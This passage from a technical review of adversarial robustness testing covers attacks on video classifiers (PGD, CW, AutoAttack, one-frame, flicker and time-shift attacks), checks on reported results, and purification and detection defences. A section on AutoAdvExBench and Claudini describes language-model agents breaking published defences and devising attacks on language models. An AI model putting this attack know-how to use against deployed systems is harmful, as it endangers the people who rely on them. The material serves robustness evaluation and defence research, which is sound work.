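They then ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for eight. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had already run PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts. AutoAttack also gave lower figures in all nine tests on randomised defences.

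The results of the individual attacks show why using four is better than using one. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for two of Mądry and colleagues' networks and two CIFAR-10 defences from 2020, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues.

| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
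| Mądry, MNIST | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Pang | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

Pang and colleagues' model kept 89.5% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% under PGD with the DLR loss. Both attacks use only gradients, so PGD with a single loss can't represent all first-order attacks. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under the same two attacks differs by only half a percentage point. Their conjecture seems to hold roughly for adversarially trained networks like theirs but can fail badly for others.

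Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, but it takes a lot of computation on video. A clip that survives all of its attacks needs at least 1,900 gradient computations and 5,000 forward passes. At the rate given earlier for TimeSformer, and assuming a forward pass takes a third as long as a full iteration, that is about ten minutes per clip, compared with about three seconds for 20 steps of PGD.

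### RobustBench today

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank image classifiers. Its main CIFAR-10 table, for an L∞ budget of 8/255, has 98 models published between 2018 and 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. The best model in Croce and Hein's 2020 test kept 59.5% accuracy at this budget. An older copy of the ranking in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, has a 2023 model in first place. That model scored 93.27% on clean images and 71.07% under attack, so attacks flipped more than a fifth of its predictions even on small photographs from only ten classes.

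The same copy has one column that flags AutoAttack results as potentially unreliable and another that gives the lowest robust accuracy any attack has achieved, so RobustBench doesn't treat the results of a fixed set of attacks as final.

PGD and CW remain common alongside AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its defence with FGSM, PGD at 20 and 100 steps, and CW, and also counts the images the model classifies correctly under every attack. Its CW test runs for 30 steps under an L∞ norm, so it is probably PGD with the CW loss.

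### Checks on a reported result

A reader can often spot a weak test from the results table alone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists many checks, and the most useful ones rely on the fact that giving an attacker more options should never make the attack worse, because the attacker can always ignore the extra ones. This holds for both video and images, but step sizes and iteration counts may not carry over from images to video.

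| What should hold | Why | Common cause if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy is no higher than clean accuracy | The attacker can leave the clip unchanged | The two figures come from different sets of videos |
| Accuracy falls as the budget grows, and eventually reaches zero | A larger budget allows everything a smaller one does | Poor step size or masked gradients |
| More steps don't raise accuracy | A longer run can keep the best result of a shorter one | The code returns the last perturbation, not the best |
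| An adaptive attack does at least as well as a grey-box one | The adaptive attacker can reuse the grey-box perturbation | Gradients through the defence are useless |
| A white-box attack does at least as well as a black-box one | The white-box attacker can do everything the black-box attacker can | Masked gradients |

With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace an archery clip with a golf clip, so a working attack must eventually reduce accuracy to zero. If accuracy levels off at 30% however large the perturbation budget gets, the attack has stopped working. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends extending the budget axis until accuracy reaches zero.

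Accuracy under attack should not exceed clean accuracy, which is the same check at a budget of zero. Small violations can occur by chance if the defence is random, or because the code attacks clips the model already misclassified and counts any that become correct.

Suppose a paper tests a purifier on a video classifier with 80% clean accuracy and reports these results at one budget:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
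|---|---|
| Grey-box PGD, 20 steps | 50% |
| Adaptive PGD, 20 steps | 64% |
| Adaptive PGD, 100 steps | 67% |
| Black-box transfer from another model | 45% |

If the abstract says that the model keeps 67% accuracy under a 100-step adaptive attack, the claim is true but misleading. The adaptive attack is weaker than both the grey-box attack and an attack made without any access to the model, and it gets weaker with more steps. Robust accuracy is at most 45% according to the paper's own table, and would probably be lower if it counted only clips that the model classifies correctly under all four attacks. Some published results on video fail at least one of these checks.

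Thermometer encoding had already failed the black-box check in its original paper, before Athalye and colleagues attacked it. With adversarial training, the model kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack, but only 67% on images made to fool a different network.

A failed check means the attack is weak, which can happen even when the defence is good. Square Attack beat both versions of PGD on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. Under the black-box check, that result suggests a problem with the gradients, but the network kept 88.5% accuracy under all four attacks. The right response to a failed check is to improve the attack and measure again.

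Three more checks are worthwhile if the tester can run the model. With the defence removed, the same attack code should bring accuracy close to zero, and if it doesn't, the code probably has a bug. Trying 100,000 or more random perturbations on a clip should not find an error that PGD missed. A model trained against PGD also needs testing with a different attack, because the training may have made PGD miss errors that another attack could find.

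*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that a useless defence could pass every check on its list, and that some of the strongest known defences don't meet all of them. It puts most weight on the adaptive attack, which requires the evaluator to work out why existing attacks fail on a particular defence and build one that succeeds.

### AI agents that build adaptive attacks

AI agents can now do part of that work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave language models the code of 51 implementations of image defences from research papers, plus 24 simplified ones written as teaching exercises. An agent had to produce 1,000 attacked images within a fixed budget. A defence counted as broken if accuracy fell below half its clean value.

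The agents worked in four stages: run the defended model, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, then extend the attack to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the early models on real defences, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. It mostly failed before any attack had started, because of messy code or steps with no simple derivative. In one case the agent got around such a step by writing its own gradient, which returned the sum of the pixels. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never worked out how to fix the gradients.

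The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and several agents combined broke 37% and 87%. These are 2025 models, so current agents can probably do better. Agents have also begun to invent attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, and the paper argues that any new defence should at least be tested against such a search.

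None of this work covers video, but running an agent on a video defence would be cheap compared with the rest of a robustness test. In the early *AutoAdvExBench* runs, the agent's model use cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. If the agent breaks the defence, anyone can check the result by running the attacked clips through the defended model. If it fails, the defence may be strong, or the agent may have got stuck on an old software library, as happened with all 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

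## Comparing the strength of PGD and CW on video

When researchers call one attack stronger than another, they may mean that it causes more errors within a fixed budget, needs a smaller perturbation, or produces perturbations that are harder to detect or remove. PGD and CW can rank differently on each of these measures. Direct comparisons on video are scarce. The main one is in *FMVP*, which mostly concerns how well defences restore the correct label after each attack.

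### Four meanings of strength

A comparison only makes sense if something is held equal, and what that is depends on the meaning of "stronger".

| "Stronger" means | Held equal | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Causes more errors | Norm and budget | Robust accuracy |
| Needs a smaller perturbation | Norm and set of clips | Distance at which each clip's label changes |
| Harder to detect | Detector and rate of false alarms | Share of attacked clips detected |
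| Harder to remove | Purifier and set of clips | Accuracy after purification |

These can conflict, as they do for the frame-averaging model from earlier. The model's margin is 1 and falls to zero when every input value moves by 1.7/255 in the direction that lowers it. The CW attack with κ = 0 stops there. PGD with a budget of 8/255 moves every value 4.7 times as far and leaves a margin of −3.7.

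Both attacks change the label within a budget of 8/255, so they cause the same number of errors. CW's perturbation is smaller, with a sum of squared changes about 1/22 of PGD's, which probably also makes it harder to detect. But it is much easier to remove. If a purifier shrinks every change by the same fraction, shrinking CW's perturbation by almost any amount restores the label, while PGD's has to shrink by about 79%.

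### Errors at the same budget

The cleanest test of the first meaning is to run PGD twice, once with cross-entropy and once with the CW loss, and keep everything else the same. *FMVP* did not run this comparison, but Mądry and colleagues ran it on images and found that accuracy under the two losses differed by about one percentage point.

The nearest evidence on video comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran PGD and AutoAttack at the same L∞ budgets. One of AutoAttack's four attacks uses the DLR loss, a rescaled margin. At 10/255 on UCF-101, a 3D ResNet-18 trained against PGD kept 39.8% accuracy under PGD and 30.4% under AutoAttack. With ordinary training, the same network kept 1.2% under PGD and 2.4% under AutoAttack, so PGD was the stronger attack in that case.

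The nine-point gap on the adversarially trained network can't be attributed to the loss, because AutoAttack also uses an automatic step size, more computation and two other kinds of attack. The PGD results also look unreliable. An attack should not raise accuracy, but a Video Swin Transformer trained against PGD had 40.2% accuracy on clean videos and 43.7% under PGD.

On images, well-tuned attacks with different losses give similar results. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a version of PGD that switches between cross-entropy, the CW loss and the DLR loss during a run. The paper compared it with two other strong attacks on 12 networks, giving each attack one run of 100 iterations. In 23 of the 24 comparisons, robust accuracy differed by less than 0.5 percentage points, and the largest difference was 0.88 points.

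Step size can matter more than the choice of loss. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, one image network kept 61.9% accuracy under PGD with a step size of ε/4 and 63.2% with a step size of 2ε, even with 100 iterations and five restarts. Kinfu and Vidal found that PGD on video misses the best attacks unless it is carefully tuned, so a badly chosen step size could easily hide any difference between the losses.

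### Perturbation size

CW should do well at finding small perturbations because it minimises the perturbation directly. *FMVP* includes a plot of 50 clips in which the CW versions lie closer to the originals than the PGD versions do. But the plot can't show which attack is better at finding small perturbations, because PGD only keeps the perturbation within a budget and doesn't minimise it.

Testers can compare L2 PGD fairly with CW by searching for the smallest budget at which PGD succeeds. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) compared the two attacks on 100 image classifiers, half convolutional networks and half transformers, using 100 images. The rank correlation between the amounts of perturbation the models tolerated under each attack was 0.71. A model that is hard to fool with PGD therefore tends to be hard to fool with CW, but the two attacks would rank many models differently. The paper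 calls CW extremely slow and uses it only for this small survey.

*Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos* (2020) lists a budget of 160, a step size of 1.0 and five iterations for L2 PGD on video. If the budget and step size use the same pixel scale, five steps move the video at most 5 units, so the budget hardly matters. If the budget is on the 0–255 scale and the step size is on the 0–1 scale, a single step exceeds the budget. A comparison with CW based on these settings would mean little until the units were known.

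### How well defences restore attacked clips

*FMVP* attacked the classifiers C3D and I3D on UCF-101 and HMDB-51, using 500 correctly classified clips from each dataset. PGD ran for ten steps of 2/255 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, while CW was the L2 attack with the settings given earlier. Both were grey-box attacks.

The paper tested its own purifier against five older defences. DiffPure adds noise to the clip and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image or video generator. It has a random version (DDPM) and a faster one (DDIM). Defence patterns are fixed patterns laid over the frames. Temporal shuffling changes the order of the frames, and FlowPure moves the clip along a learned path towards clean data. The table gives the percentage of fooled clips that each defence restored, with PGD first and CW second.

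| Defence | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure-DDPM | 70 / 81 | 75 / 82 | 72 / 83 | 77 / 81 |
| DiffPure-DDIM | 72 / 75 | 84 / 83 | 74 / 77 | 81 / 83 |
| Defence patterns | 56 / 44 | 51 / 49 | 58 / 45 | 49 / 58 |
| Temporal shuffling | 74 / 79 | 71 / 70 | 76 / 81 | 74 / 73 |
| FlowPure | 77 / 82 | 81 / 79 | 75 / 82 | 83 / 84 |

The defences restored more clips after CW in 13 of the 20 cases and more after PGD in the other seven. The average difference was only two percentage points. DiffPure-DDPM did better against CW than against PGD in every case, by 4 to 11 points. Defence patterns did much worse against CW on UCF-101, but nine points better against it with I3D on HMDB-51.

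Whether PGD or CW is harder to undo can also depend on which attack the purifier was trained on. *FMVP* trained one version of its purifier on PGD clips and another on CW clips. On C3D, averaged over the two datasets, the version trained on PGD restored 87.5% of clips after PGD and 81.0% after CW. The version trained on CW restored 78.5% after PGD and 89.5% after CW.

The results on images are more consistent. *FlowPure* (2025) used the same attack settings on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Without a defence, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less under either attack. The paper tested six purifiers that had not been trained on CW:

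| Purifier | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.1% | 89.8% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| GDMP | 91.5% | 92.4% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| LM | 67.6% | 78.7% | 26.9% | 40.0% |
| ADBM | 89.1% | 90.3% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| FlowPure, trained on random noise | 88.8% | 89.4% | 59.6% | 60.7% |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 92.2% | 91.5% | 52.9% | 66.7% |

Accuracy was higher under CW in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but usually by only about one point. The exception was the FlowPure version trained on PGD, which was slightly more accurate under PGD on CIFAR-10. The gap was large only for that version on CIFAR-100 and for LM, which adjusts the image to make it more likely under a diffusion model.

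### Why small perturbations may be easier to remove

With κ = 0, the CW attack stops just past the decision boundary, so a small change in the right direction can restore the original label. Unless the tester stops it early, PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label has changed, so the wrong class often ends with a much higher score than the original class. This fits the earlier result from Xu and colleagues, in which reducing brightness undid most CW perturbations but very few from I-FGSM.

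Modern purifiers change the clip much more than brightness reduction does, which may be why the gap in *FMVP* is so much smaller. The paper measures how far purified clips are from the originals by their peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / root-mean-square error)

On UCF-101 with C3D, PGD clips purified by DiffPure-DDPM had a PSNR of 28.1 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10/255. PGD could change each value by at most 8/255, so the purified clips were further from the originals than the attacked clips had been. For purified CW clips, the error was about 11/255, probably many times the size of the attack's perturbation.

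The purifier thus replaces a perturbation designed to fool the classifier with a larger, mostly random one. The effects of random changes of this size on the margin largely cancel out, as with PGD's random start. Purification can work well against both PGD and CW, and when it does, the size of the original perturbation matters less.

Defence patterns may have done so badly against CW on UCF-101 because they add a fixed pattern and leave the attack's changes underneath. This may not remove enough of a perturbation fitted closely to one clip. *FlowPure* describes CW perturbations as smaller but highly specialised, and uses this to explain why a purifier trained on CW images handled PGD badly on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 28.7% under PGD and 75.5% under CW. No one has tested whether the same explanation holds for defence patterns on video.

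The classifier can also matter more than the attack. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* tested I-FGSM at 4/255 and the colour-flickering attack. With shuffling, I3D correctly classified 94.1% of the I-FGSM clips and 82.8% of the flickering clips. X3D, a smaller convolutional network, also with shuffling, did worse on the I-FGSM clips (37.6%) than on the flickering clips (73.3%). The paper shuffled X3D's frames over a wider range than I3D's because perturbations made for X3D tend to keep working when moved to a nearby frame.

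### How much weight the video results can bear

The two attacks in *FMVP* differ in norm, perturbation size and computation as well as in loss. On the paper's 16-frame clips, PGD's budget allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 24. The CW attack had no fixed limit, but its objective kept the perturbation small. PGD made ten gradient computations per clip and CW up to 450. The results compare these two combinations of settings and give very little evidence about which loss or search method is better.

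*FMVP* computes robust accuracy only on the clips where an attack succeeded, which can also change which attack looks stronger. With C3D on UCF-101, defence patterns restored 56% of clips after PGD and 44% after CW, so CW looks stronger. But suppose PGD had fooled all 500 clips and CW only 300. The defence would restore 132 of the 300 clips that CW fooled. If it also kept 93% of the other 200 correct, which was its clean accuracy in the CW tests, another 186 would be right. Accuracy over all 500 clips would then be 63.6% after CW and 56% after PGD, making CW the weaker attack. In this example, the order reverses once CW fails on more than about a quarter of the clips, and the paper doesn't report how often it failed.

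Chance variation also makes the two attacks hard to compare. A defence's clean accuracy shouldn't depend on which attack is tested, but for DiffPure-DDPM with I3D on HMDB-51 it was 88% in the PGD tests, 94% in the CW tests and 95% in the adaptive-attack tests. Most of the PGD–CW differences in the table are no larger than this spread.

The number of clips is also uncertain. The tables give accuracies to one decimal place, but every individual figure ends in .0. With 500 clips, each clip accounts for 0.2 points, so the figures must have been rounded or come from fewer clips, perhaps 100. If the results for the two attacks are treated as independent, chance could explain a difference of five or six points with 500 clips, and even the differences of 11 to 13 points with 100 clips. At least one average is also wrong. FlowPure's PGD results on I3D are 75% and 83%, which average 79%, but the table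 gives 80.5%.

The results suggest that generative purifiers tend to undo a small CW perturbation somewhat more easily than a PGD perturbation at 8/255. The evidence is stronger for images than for video, and the pattern doesn't hold for every defence.

### Detection

*FMVP*'s purifier can also detect attacked clips. Its network predicts how a clip should change to become clean, and the L2 norm of its first prediction is the detection score. Attacked clips should need more correction and so score higher.

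The paper reports a detection AUC (area under the curve) of 0.98 for PGD and 0.79 for CW. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked clip higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUC of 0.79 would be hard to use in practice because catching most attacked clips would also mean flagging many clean ones.

*FlowPure* found the same pattern on images, using the same kind of score. It detected PGD almost perfectly, and more easily as the budget grew, while the scores for CW images overlapped with those for clean ones. The paper attributes this to the smaller size of CW perturbations. But BEYOND, a detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself, was generally better than FlowPure at detecting CW. A small perturbation is therefore hard to detect by its size, but may still be detectable in other ways, such as by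 checking whether the label changes when the image is cropped or flipped.

Attacks that make a model confident in its wrong answers can also be easier to detect. In *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024) tested four detectors on Kinetics-400 clips attacked with PGD, FGSM, a one-frame attack and a flickering attack. PGD made the four video models most confident in their wrong answers, with average probabilities of 0.92 to 0.99. It was also the easiest attack to detect, with an average AUC of 0.89. The flickering attack produced wrong answers with average probabilities of 0.06 to 0.39, and its average AUC was 0.58.

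One of their detectors compares the video model's class probabilities with those from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It averaged an AUC of 0.47 on flickering clips. A second version ignored the video model's confidence and used only its predicted label, which raised the average to 0.88. CW was not tested, but with κ = 0 it also produces wrong answers with little confidence, so it would probably get past the first version more easily than the second.

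Perturbing fewer frames doesn't always make an attack harder to detect. In *PAT*, Thakur and Li trained a detector on artificial noise and tested it on UCF-101. Its AUC was 97.6% for an optimised attack on 9 of 40 frames and 94.1% for an attack on all frames. When they trained the detector on real attacked videos, the 9-frame attack was harder to detect, with an AUC of 93.4% compared with 99.8% for the attack on all frames.

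Video may also make small perturbations easier to detect because a detector can combine evidence from many frames. *USAD* (2026) tests whether 40 frames from an attacked video come from the same distribution as 40 clean frames. Averaging over 40 independent frames reduces random variation by a factor of about 6, so a shift too small to notice in one frame can be detectable across the clip. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so the gain is smaller in practice. *USAD* tested the method on a sparse video attack, and nobody seems to have tried it on CW clips.

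### What the frequency analysis adds

*FMVP* also compared the power spectra of clean and attacked videos. A power spectrum shows how much of a frame's variation lies in coarse shapes (low frequencies) and how much in fine detail (high frequencies). PGD clearly increased the power at high frequencies, while CW left the spectrum almost unchanged.

The rise doesn't necessarily mean that PGD specifically targets high frequencies. Natural video has most of its energy at low frequencies, so even random noise, which has equal energy at all frequencies, would produce a visible rise at high ones. If PGD moves each value up or down by 8/255 and neighbouring values often move in opposite directions, much of the added energy is in fine detail, where the video has little.

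Size alone could also explain most of the difference between the two attacks. The total energy in a perturbation's spectrum equals its squared L2 norm, so a PGD perturbation with a norm of 24 has 144 times the energy of a CW perturbation with a norm of 2. Even if both had the same mix of frequencies, only PGD's would be visible in the plot. To compare the shapes of the spectra, a tester should compute the spectrum of each perturbation without the video and scale both to the same total energy.

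The mix of frequencies in CW perturbations matters for defences that filter out fine detail. If CW perturbations have the same mix as PGD ones, a filter designed for PGD should remove the same share of both. If they contain more low frequencies, the filter would remove a smaller share of the CW perturbation, even though that perturbation is smaller overall.

### A fair comparison

To compare how many errors the two losses cause at a fixed budget, the tester should run L∞ PGD with cross-entropy and with the CW loss on the same clips, using the same budget, iterations, restarts and random starts. The tester needs to tune the step size separately for each loss, preferably on clips outside the final test, because the best step for cross-entropy may not be the best for the CW loss. Testing at several budgets shows whether the same loss causes more errors at each one.

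Results should be compared clip by clip. In this made-up test of 500 clips, the two losses break mostly the same ones:

| Outcome | Clips |
|---|---|
| Both losses succeed | 425 |
| Only cross-entropy succeeds | 5 |
| Only the CW loss succeeds | 15 |
| Neither succeeds | 55 |

Robust accuracy is 14% under cross-entropy and 12% under the CW loss. Of the 20 clips that only one loss broke, the CW loss broke 15. If the losses were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, although the difference would look like chance if the tester compared just the two accuracies. Counting a clip as broken when either loss succeeds gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy of 11%.

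The combined attack uses twice as much computation as either run alone. To find out whether using both losses helps, a tester should therefore compare it with an attack that uses one loss and twice as many restarts.

To compare perturbation sizes, the full CW attack needs to be tested against L2 PGD. L2 PGD can search over nine budgets with 50 iterations at each, which takes the same 450 gradient computations as *FMVP*'s CW schedule. The tester then records the smallest successful perturbation each attack finds for every clip and can plot robust accuracy against the L2 budget for both attacks. Which attack is stronger may depend on the budget.

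Tests of detection and purification defences need two comparisons of PGD and CW. The first uses the smallest successful perturbation from each attack, so that PGD isn't easier to detect just because it used its full budget. The second raises κ until the CW clips are misclassified by about the same margin as the PGD clips, since that margin affects how easily a purifier can restore the label. In both comparisons, the tester should report the perturbation sizes and the accuracy without a defence, and should measure accuracy after purification on all clips, including those on which the attack failed.

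## Attacks that exploit the time dimension

PGD and CW treat a clip as one large array. They can change every frame, and frame order affects them only through the network's gradients. Among attacks that exploit the time dimension, some change only a few frames, one adds a single colour to each frame, and another searches for a perturbation that still works when the clip shifts in time. These attacks rarely cause more errors than PGD on an undefended model, but some get past a defence that stops PGD.

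### Penalising the number of frames

The sparse attack in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* has much the same form as the CW attack, but it measures the size of the perturbation with the L2,1 norm, which adds up the L2 norms of the separate frames:

‖δ‖₂,₁ = ‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … + ‖δ_T‖₂

Minimizing the L2,1 norm concentrates the change in a few frames. Suppose a clip has two frames, and the gradient of the margin has an L2 norm of 2 on the first and 1 on the second. To lower the margin by 1 with the smallest L2 norm, an attack changes the first frame by 0.4 and the second by 0.2. With the smallest L2,1 norm, it changes the first frame by 0.5 and leaves the second alone.

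The paper's attack targeted a model that extracts features from each frame and passes them in order to a recurrent network. The recurrent network carries information forward from frame to frame, so the effect of an early perturbation spreads to later frames. Perturbing a single frame fooled the model on 59.7% of clips.

Convolutional video networks don't pass information forward in this way, but the attack still works on them. *Just One Moment* reports that the attack fooled I3D on 81% of clips, SlowFast on 72% and ir-CSN, a 3D convolutional network with filters that need less computation, on 68%. The paper doesn't give the size of these perturbations or the number of frames they changed, so these rates can't be compared with the 59.7%.

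### Choosing frames by their gradients

In *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, Inkawhich et al. (2018) chose frames more directly. The model they attacked takes 11 frames, computes the optical flow between each pair of neighbouring frames, and classifies the ten resulting flow fields. They estimated flow with FlowNet 2.0, a neural network, so that gradients could pass through the flow step to the pixels. Each frame except the first and last contributes to two flow fields, so its gradient is the sum of two parts, one from each field.

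The attack measures each frame's saliency as the average magnitude of the gradient within that frame. It applies one FGSM step of size ε to the most salient frame, checks the label, and moves on to the next frame if the label hasn't changed. One version uses the gradients from the clean clip throughout, while the other recomputes them after every frame. Neither changes a frame twice. The table gives accuracy on 11-frame clips from UCF-101, with budgets on a scale from 0 to 1.

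| Budget | FGSM on all frames | One frame at a time, original gradients | One frame at a time, new gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.005 (1.3/255) | 25.7% | 25.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.015 (3.8/255) | 23.6% | 22.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.035 (8.9/255) | 12.9% | 11.1% | 0.1% |

Attacking frame by frame made little difference on its own. Nearly all the improvement came from recomputing the gradients, which PGD also does at every step. Inkawhich and colleagues compared their attack only with FGSM, so the results don't show that choosing frames beats PGD.

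Successful attacks with new gradients changed only two to three of the 11 frames on average, and more than 40% of them changed just one. In one rowing clip, changing two frames was enough to make the model label it front crawl.

The attack depends heavily on the flow algorithm. At a budget of 0.005, perturbations computed through FlowNet 2.0 lowered accuracy only from 69.6% to 62.5% on a classifier that used TV-L1, a standard flow algorithm. Testing such a classifier with these perturbations could therefore make it look much more robust than it is.

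### Why one frame can be enough

*Just One Moment* studies which frame is best to attack. It runs I-FGSM for 30 iterations on one frame and leaves the other 31 unchanged, then repeats this for every position in the clip. The tests used 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos. The table gives the share of clips fooled by attacking each model's weakest position.

| Model | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
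| I3D | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

On I3D and SlowFast, every fourth frame was much easier to attack than the others because of how the networks sample time. I3D's first layer has filters that span five frames and move two frames at a time. In the tested model, the average weights on those five frames were 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame accounts for more than half of the total weight. The next layer keeps only every second output. In the outputs it keeps, the heavily weighted frames are 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31, the same frames that were easiest to attack.

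The tested version of SlowFast sends all 32 frames to its Fast pathway but only every fourth frame to its Slow pathway. The eight weak positions are the frames that enter both pathways. An attack on any other frame reaches only the Fast pathway.

ir-CSN doesn't skip frames in its first layers, so it has no such pattern. Its frames are all fairly easy to attack, and even the hardest position gave a success rate of 75.4% at 16/255. Positions near the start and end of the clip were somewhat weaker, which the paper attributes to the zeros that the network adds beyond the edges.

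A tester can find the weak frame positions without gradients by adding random noise to one frame at a time. Noise of up to 64 brightness levels fooled the models on few clips, but it did so most often at the weakest positions. A sample of 100 clips was enough to identify those positions.

The regular spacing also helps an attacker who doesn't know where the clip starts. On I3D and SlowFast, perturbing frames 1, 10, 19 and 24 of every 32 ensures that one falls on a weak position, because their remainders after division by four are all different. A single pattern computed from 1,000 videos and applied to these frames in new videos fooled both models on more than 70% of clips, though it needed a perturbation budget of at least 32/255.

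Viewers hardly notice a perturbation that lasts for one frame. Fifteen people compared original and attacked videos, and reported a difference no more often than when they compared two identical videos. They noticed the same perturbations much more often when they saw the frame as a still image. An L∞ budget doesn't account for how long a perturbation lasts, since it treats a change to one frame and the same change to all 32 as equally large.

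### One colour offset per frame

The flickering attack that Pony, Naeh and Mannor describe in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* gives every frame its own red, green and blue offsets, which it adds to all the pixels in that frame. The version of I3D they attacked takes 90 frames, so the attack sets only 270 numbers, while PGD could change about 13.5 million.

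The attack minimises a modified CW loss plus a thickness penalty, which limits the size of the offsets, and a roughness penalty, which limits how quickly they change from frame to frame. The modification makes the gradient of the loss fade gradually once the label has changed, so that the penalties can shrink the flicker.

When Pony and colleagues attacked a clip of someone juggling, penalising only thickness (the size of the offset) gave an average offset of 3.0% of the pixel range. Penalising only roughness (how sharply the offset changes between frames) gave 7.5%, but they found this larger flicker less noticeable because it changed more smoothly. Smoothness doesn't always hide flickering attacks, since viewers in the one-frame study spotted them easily.

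With a separate flicker for each video, the attack fooled I3D on every clip, with an average offset of about 1% of the pixel range. A universal flicker, which uses the same offsets for every video, needs much larger ones. Pony and colleagues compared it with random flicker under the same limit:

| Largest offset | Universal flicker, I3D | Random flicker, I3D |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (13/255) | 26% | 12% |
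| 10% (26/255) | 58% | 24% |
| 15% (38/255) | 78% | 34% |
| 20% (51/255) | 93% | 48% |

The last column matters because large brightness changes cause misclassifications even without optimisation, and quoting only the 93% would attribute them all to the optimisation.

An attacker can also produce the flicker with a lamp. Pony and colleagues trained a universal pattern with random time shifts so that it would work from any starting frame, and it still fooled I3D on 83% of clips. They then played flicker patterns through a colour-changing LED bulb in a room with a camera. In one demonstration, the bulb played a pattern made for that scene, and I3D labelled ironing as drawing. PGD's perturbations differ from pixel to pixel, so a single bulb can't reproduce them.

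### Averaging gradients over time shifts

The earlier results for C3D suggest that the effect of a perturbation from a plain gradient attack depends closely on each frame's position in the clip. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* confirms this by freezing attacked videos, repeating one attacked frame throughout the clip. Freezing raised I3D's accuracy from 0.3% to 61.1%, not far below the 69.1% it reached on frozen clean videos. Each copy of the frame still carried the perturbation made for it, but most copies were no longer at the position that perturbation was made for.

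Wei, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, designed an attack that depends less on position. At each step it makes shifted copies of the attacked clip, moving the frames up to L places earlier or later, with frames that fall off one end reappearing at the other. It computes a gradient for each copy, shifts the gradients back and averages them:

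g = Σ ωᵢ · shift₋ᵢ(∇L(shiftᵢ(x + δ), y)), for i from −L to L

The weights ωᵢ follow a bell curve. With the paper's setting of L = 7, there are 15 copies. The unshifted clip gets about 17% of the weight, and a copy shifted by seven frames gets about 0.2%. The attack then runs FGSM or I-FGSM with g in place of the usual gradient. The paper's pseudocode does not take the sign of g, but an implementation should, because both FGSM and I-FGSM use the sign of the gradient.

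Wei and colleagues built the method for black-box attacks that transfer perturbations between models. They first measured how much models agree about which frames matter, by blanking each frame in turn and recording how much the loss rose. The rank correlation of these scores between different architectures was only 0.06 to 0.13, so a perturbation fitted to the frames that matter to one model may miss the frames that matter to another.

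In tests on six models at a budget of 16/255, temporal translation had reported average success rates of 61.6% on Kinetics-400 and 48.6% on UCF-101. With ten steps, it raised success by more than 30 percentage points over I-FGSM when the perturbations were generated on a non-local network (I3D with attention-like layers) or SlowFast. It helped little when they were generated on a temporal pyramid network, which seems less sensitive to the timing of frames. Small shifts also worked better than random ones, with a 43% success rate compared with 23% in one ten-step comparison.

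The method computes 15 gradients per step, so ten steps take 150 gradient computations. A fair comparison would give PGD the same number.

### Newer attacks

Attacks can also learn which frames to change. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) trained two agents by trial and error, one to pick frames and the other to pick small patches within them. The attack adds noise, blur or dead pixels to those patches until the label changes, then removes unnecessary distortion. It uses only the model's outputs and makes at most 10,000 queries per video.

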